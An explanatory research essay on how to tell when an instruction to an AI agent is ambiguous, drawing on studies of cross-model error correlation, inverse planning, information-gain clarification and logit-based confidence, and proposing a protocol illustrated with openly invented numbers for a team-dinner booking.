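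Choosing models from different developers may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors were about equally correlated within and across model families. The paper lists shared text, properties of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes.

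A wrong forecast isn't quite the same as a default. Responses to open-ended requests are closer to plans. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared such responses from 25 models, with 50 per model. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would tend to come from one if each model had its own distinctive answers.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that this line of work exaggerates the similarity, because any two answers to the same prompt have a lot in common. Of the pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the original paper's threshold for convergence. But ordinary pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity.

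Comparing plans from several models is still a better test than using one model. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity was 0.86 between responses from the same model and 0.75 between responses from different models. Most pairs of models were more alike than people were, whose responses had a similarity of 0.66. So if one model's plans all agree, trying other models is an easy next step, but asking people is a better test.

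### How likely the author was to write it

Changing the model doesn't help us recognise a clear request for something every model would have done anyway. For that we need the likelihood p(i|P), the probability that someone who wanted plan P would write instruction i.

CLIPS, the system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, estimates this separately from the prior:

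1. It lists the goals the person might have and gives each the same prior probability.
2. For each goal, a planner works out what the person would do and what they would expect the assistant to do.
3. It picks out a few important actions from that joint plan, and a language model scores how probable the person's actual words are as a way of asking for them.
4. It multiplies this score by the probability of the actions the person has already taken and rescales the results to add up to 1.

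In one of the test games, a person and a robot collect keys to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. If the person asks for "a red key" when there are three, CLIPS can infer which one the person needs from where they have been heading. Over 30 such problems, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. The average for 100 human participants was 0.67.

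The researchers scored the words with older base models because those models' probabilities were more spread out. A post-trained model might give nearly all its probability to one way of phrasing a request, so it would poorly estimate how likely people are to use another.

Suppose that, before the manager makes the dinner request, a restaurant and catering are equally likely. A manager who wants a meal out might be 1.5 times as likely to write "Book the team a dinner on Friday" as one who wants a meal in the office. The odds become 60:40, and the entropy over goals is 0.97 bits. For "Take the team out to a restaurant on Friday", the ratio might be 49, so the odds become 98:2 and the entropy falls to 0.14 bits. An agent with a strong default would book a restaurant in both cases, but the likelihood ratios still distinguish the clear instruction from the ambiguous one.

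The even prior is useful here because it ignores how common each wish is. An agent deciding what to book should consider that most managers want a restaurant, but that doesn't make the instruction any clearer.

CLIPS has to enumerate every goal, which is possible with four gems or a dozen household tasks but not with everything a manager could want. If a meal in the office isn't on the list, the system will assign the restaurant a high probability. The language model has to estimate how people who want catering write, so its scores may be wrong. The ratio of 1.5 is an assumption, and a researcher would have to check it against real managers' requests.

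### What a clarifying question is worth

An agent that suspects an instruction is missing a detail still has to choose what to ask. CLAIM generates three candidate questions, simulates an answer to each, and puts each extended query to its five models again. It then picks the question that most reduces the entropy of the models' answers. When Yang and colleagues left out this step, the share of questions that asked about the right detail fell from 55% to 43% on ClariLM-test.

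But if all five models agree, the entropy is 0 and no question can reduce it. By this measure, asking about a default that all the models share gains no information, even if the default is wrong.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, measure how far a question and its answer move the model towards the user's true goal. The value of a question is

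R = (1/L) [ log p(G|x,Q,A) − log p(G|x) ]

where x is the conversation so far, Q is the question, A is the user's answer, and G is the text of the true goal, which is L tokens long. If the agent asks nothing, R is 0.

Suppose a model gives a restaurant a probability of 0.98 and catering 0.02, and the manager's answer swaps the two probabilities. The entropy is 0.14 bits before and after, so a measure like CLAIM's gives the question a value of zero. But if the manager wants catering, the probability of the true goal has risen by a factor of 49, or 5.6 bits ignoring the division by length. If the manager wants a restaurant, a question that settles the matter is worth 0.03 bits. If 40 out of a hundred managers want catering, the average value is about 2.3 bits, although the plan entropy before the question is 0.14 bits for all of them.

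Deng and colleagues used this quantity as a reward to train a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to about 27%, and the small model asked only 1.2 questions per task. The agent they studied most closely succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with the vague request and on only 18% when it had the user's full intent from the start, so missing information was not the main obstacle for that agent.

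They also trained a version without the second term of the formula, which rewarded a high probability of the goal after the answer, regardless of its probability before. With the same agent, the success rate was 12.8%, compared with 17.8% for the full version. This is puzzling because their training procedure compares each candidate question with the average of the others for the same conversation. The second term is the same for all of them, so it should cancel out. The difference may come from how the two versions treated the option of not asking, or from chance.

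The larger limitation is that calculating the reward, R, requires the true goal. A benchmark supplies that goal during training, and afterwards the small model asks questions without calculating R. Nobody can calculate R for a new instruction until its author has explained what they meant.

### When every sample agrees

Another approach uses the model's internal scores to detect uncertainty. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so scores of 12 and 8 for two tokens give the same probabilities as scores of 6 and 2, about 98% and 2%.

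Ma, Pan and colleagues (*Semantic Energy*, 2025) argue that the lost information matters, because higher logits can indicate that a model was trained more on similar material. They sample several answers and cluster them as for semantic entropy. They then average the logits of the chosen tokens over each cluster and reverse the sign, so a lower "energy" means greater confidence.

This gives a score even when all the answers fall into one cluster. Among these unanimous cases, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher energy than a randomly chosen right one 59% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. Semantic entropy is always 0 in these cases, so it does no better than chance (50%). For Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese questions, about 44% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so even a modest improvement is useful.

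The test measured errors on factual questions, and there is little reason to expect the method to detect ambiguity. Models have presumably seen many texts about booking restaurants for a team, so a restaurant plan could have high logits and low energy. That would show that the model is familiar with the plan, but not whether this manager wanted to eat in the office. Ma and colleagues also caution that training does not directly control the overall size of the logits, so the logits only loosely reflect confidence.

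The classifier trained on Llama's internal states detected signs of ambiguity there, but it learned from labelled questions, which Semantic Energy doesn't have.

### A combined protocol for the dinner request

The protocol below combines the methods above because several of them fail in different cases. Nobody has validated it, and the numbers are invented to show the expected pattern.

1. **Plan entropy.** Decide which plans count as the same, then sample 30 plans from the instruction at temperature 1. Here, two plans match if they use the same restaurant or caterer.
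2. **Clarifications.** Have a model and someone who knows the office list what the manager could have meant. Add each reading to the instruction, sample ten plans for each, and separate the disagreement between readings from the entropy within them.
3. **Alternative instructions.** Write five other requests for a team meal that don't name a venue, and sample ten plans from each. Their combined distribution serves as the prior for calculating information gain.
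4. **Other readers.** Ask ten people what they think the manager wants before they see any plans. Compute the entropy of their readings, not of the restaurants they would choose.

Suppose the agent usually books a Thai restaurant when nobody names a venue. Across the alternative instructions, it chooses the Thai restaurant in 80% of plans, and a pizzeria, a Greek restaurant, a caterer and Da Marco in 5% each. The four restaurants are the team's usual ones.

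| Instruction | Plan entropy | Disagreement between readings | Entropy within a reading | Information gain | Spread of people's readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: "Book a table for eight at Da Marco" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.32 | 0 |
| Clear, and matches the default: "Book a table for eight at the Thai restaurant" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Strong default: "Book the team a dinner on Friday" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
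| Free choice of means: "Book a table at any of our four usual restaurants" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.32 | 0 |

All values are in bits. Given the vague request, the agent books the Thai restaurant every time, but it switches to the caterer when given the clarification that the team will eat in the office. Of the ten people, six think the manager wants a meal out and four think the manager wants one in the office.

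Plan entropy is the same for the first three instructions. Information gain sets the request for Da Marco apart, because the agent would rarely have chosen that restaurant otherwise. It does not distinguish the request for the Thai restaurant from the vague one, but the clarifications and the human readers do. For the request that allows any of the four restaurants, the agent's plans vary, but people agree on what the manager wants, so a clarifying question would serve no purpose.

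If an agent without a strong default received the vague request, its plans would split between the restaurant and the caterer. Plan entropy would work as intended in this case, because it would be about 1 bit and most of it would disappear once the agent knew which reading was meant.

The zero for disagreement in the last row depends on a sensible list of readings. If the list treats each of the four restaurants as a separate reading, all 2 bits move from the entropy within a reading to the disagreement between readings, and the free choice of restaurant looks like doubt about the goal. People can prevent this by also answering whether the manager would mind if the agent booked one of the other restaurants.

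Five models could replace the ten people at much lower cost, but the last column would then be much weaker evidence, since matching answers may only reflect a shared default. If the models give different answers about what the manager wants, that is a reason to look more closely.

For the vague request, the protocol requires 30 plans for the first step, 20 for two readings and 50 for the alternatives, along with ten people's time. Asking the manager one question would take far less work, so the protocol makes more sense for research, or for checking a type of instruction that an agent will receive thousands of times.

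It can also miss a gap completely. If the manager forgets to mention a colleague's nut allergy and no plan from a model or person accounts for it, the request for a table at Da Marco will still have the values in the first row.

Researchers could test the protocol by taking complete instructions and deleting one detail from each. The deleted details should include some that the model fills in correctly by default, some that it fills in wrongly, and some that the instruction's author doesn't care about. Someone who doesn't know which details were deleted could then classify the instructions from the measurements alone. The results should be compared with those of two simpler methods, having a model judge the instruction's text and always asking a clarifying question, because the extra measurements are worthwhile only if they beat both.
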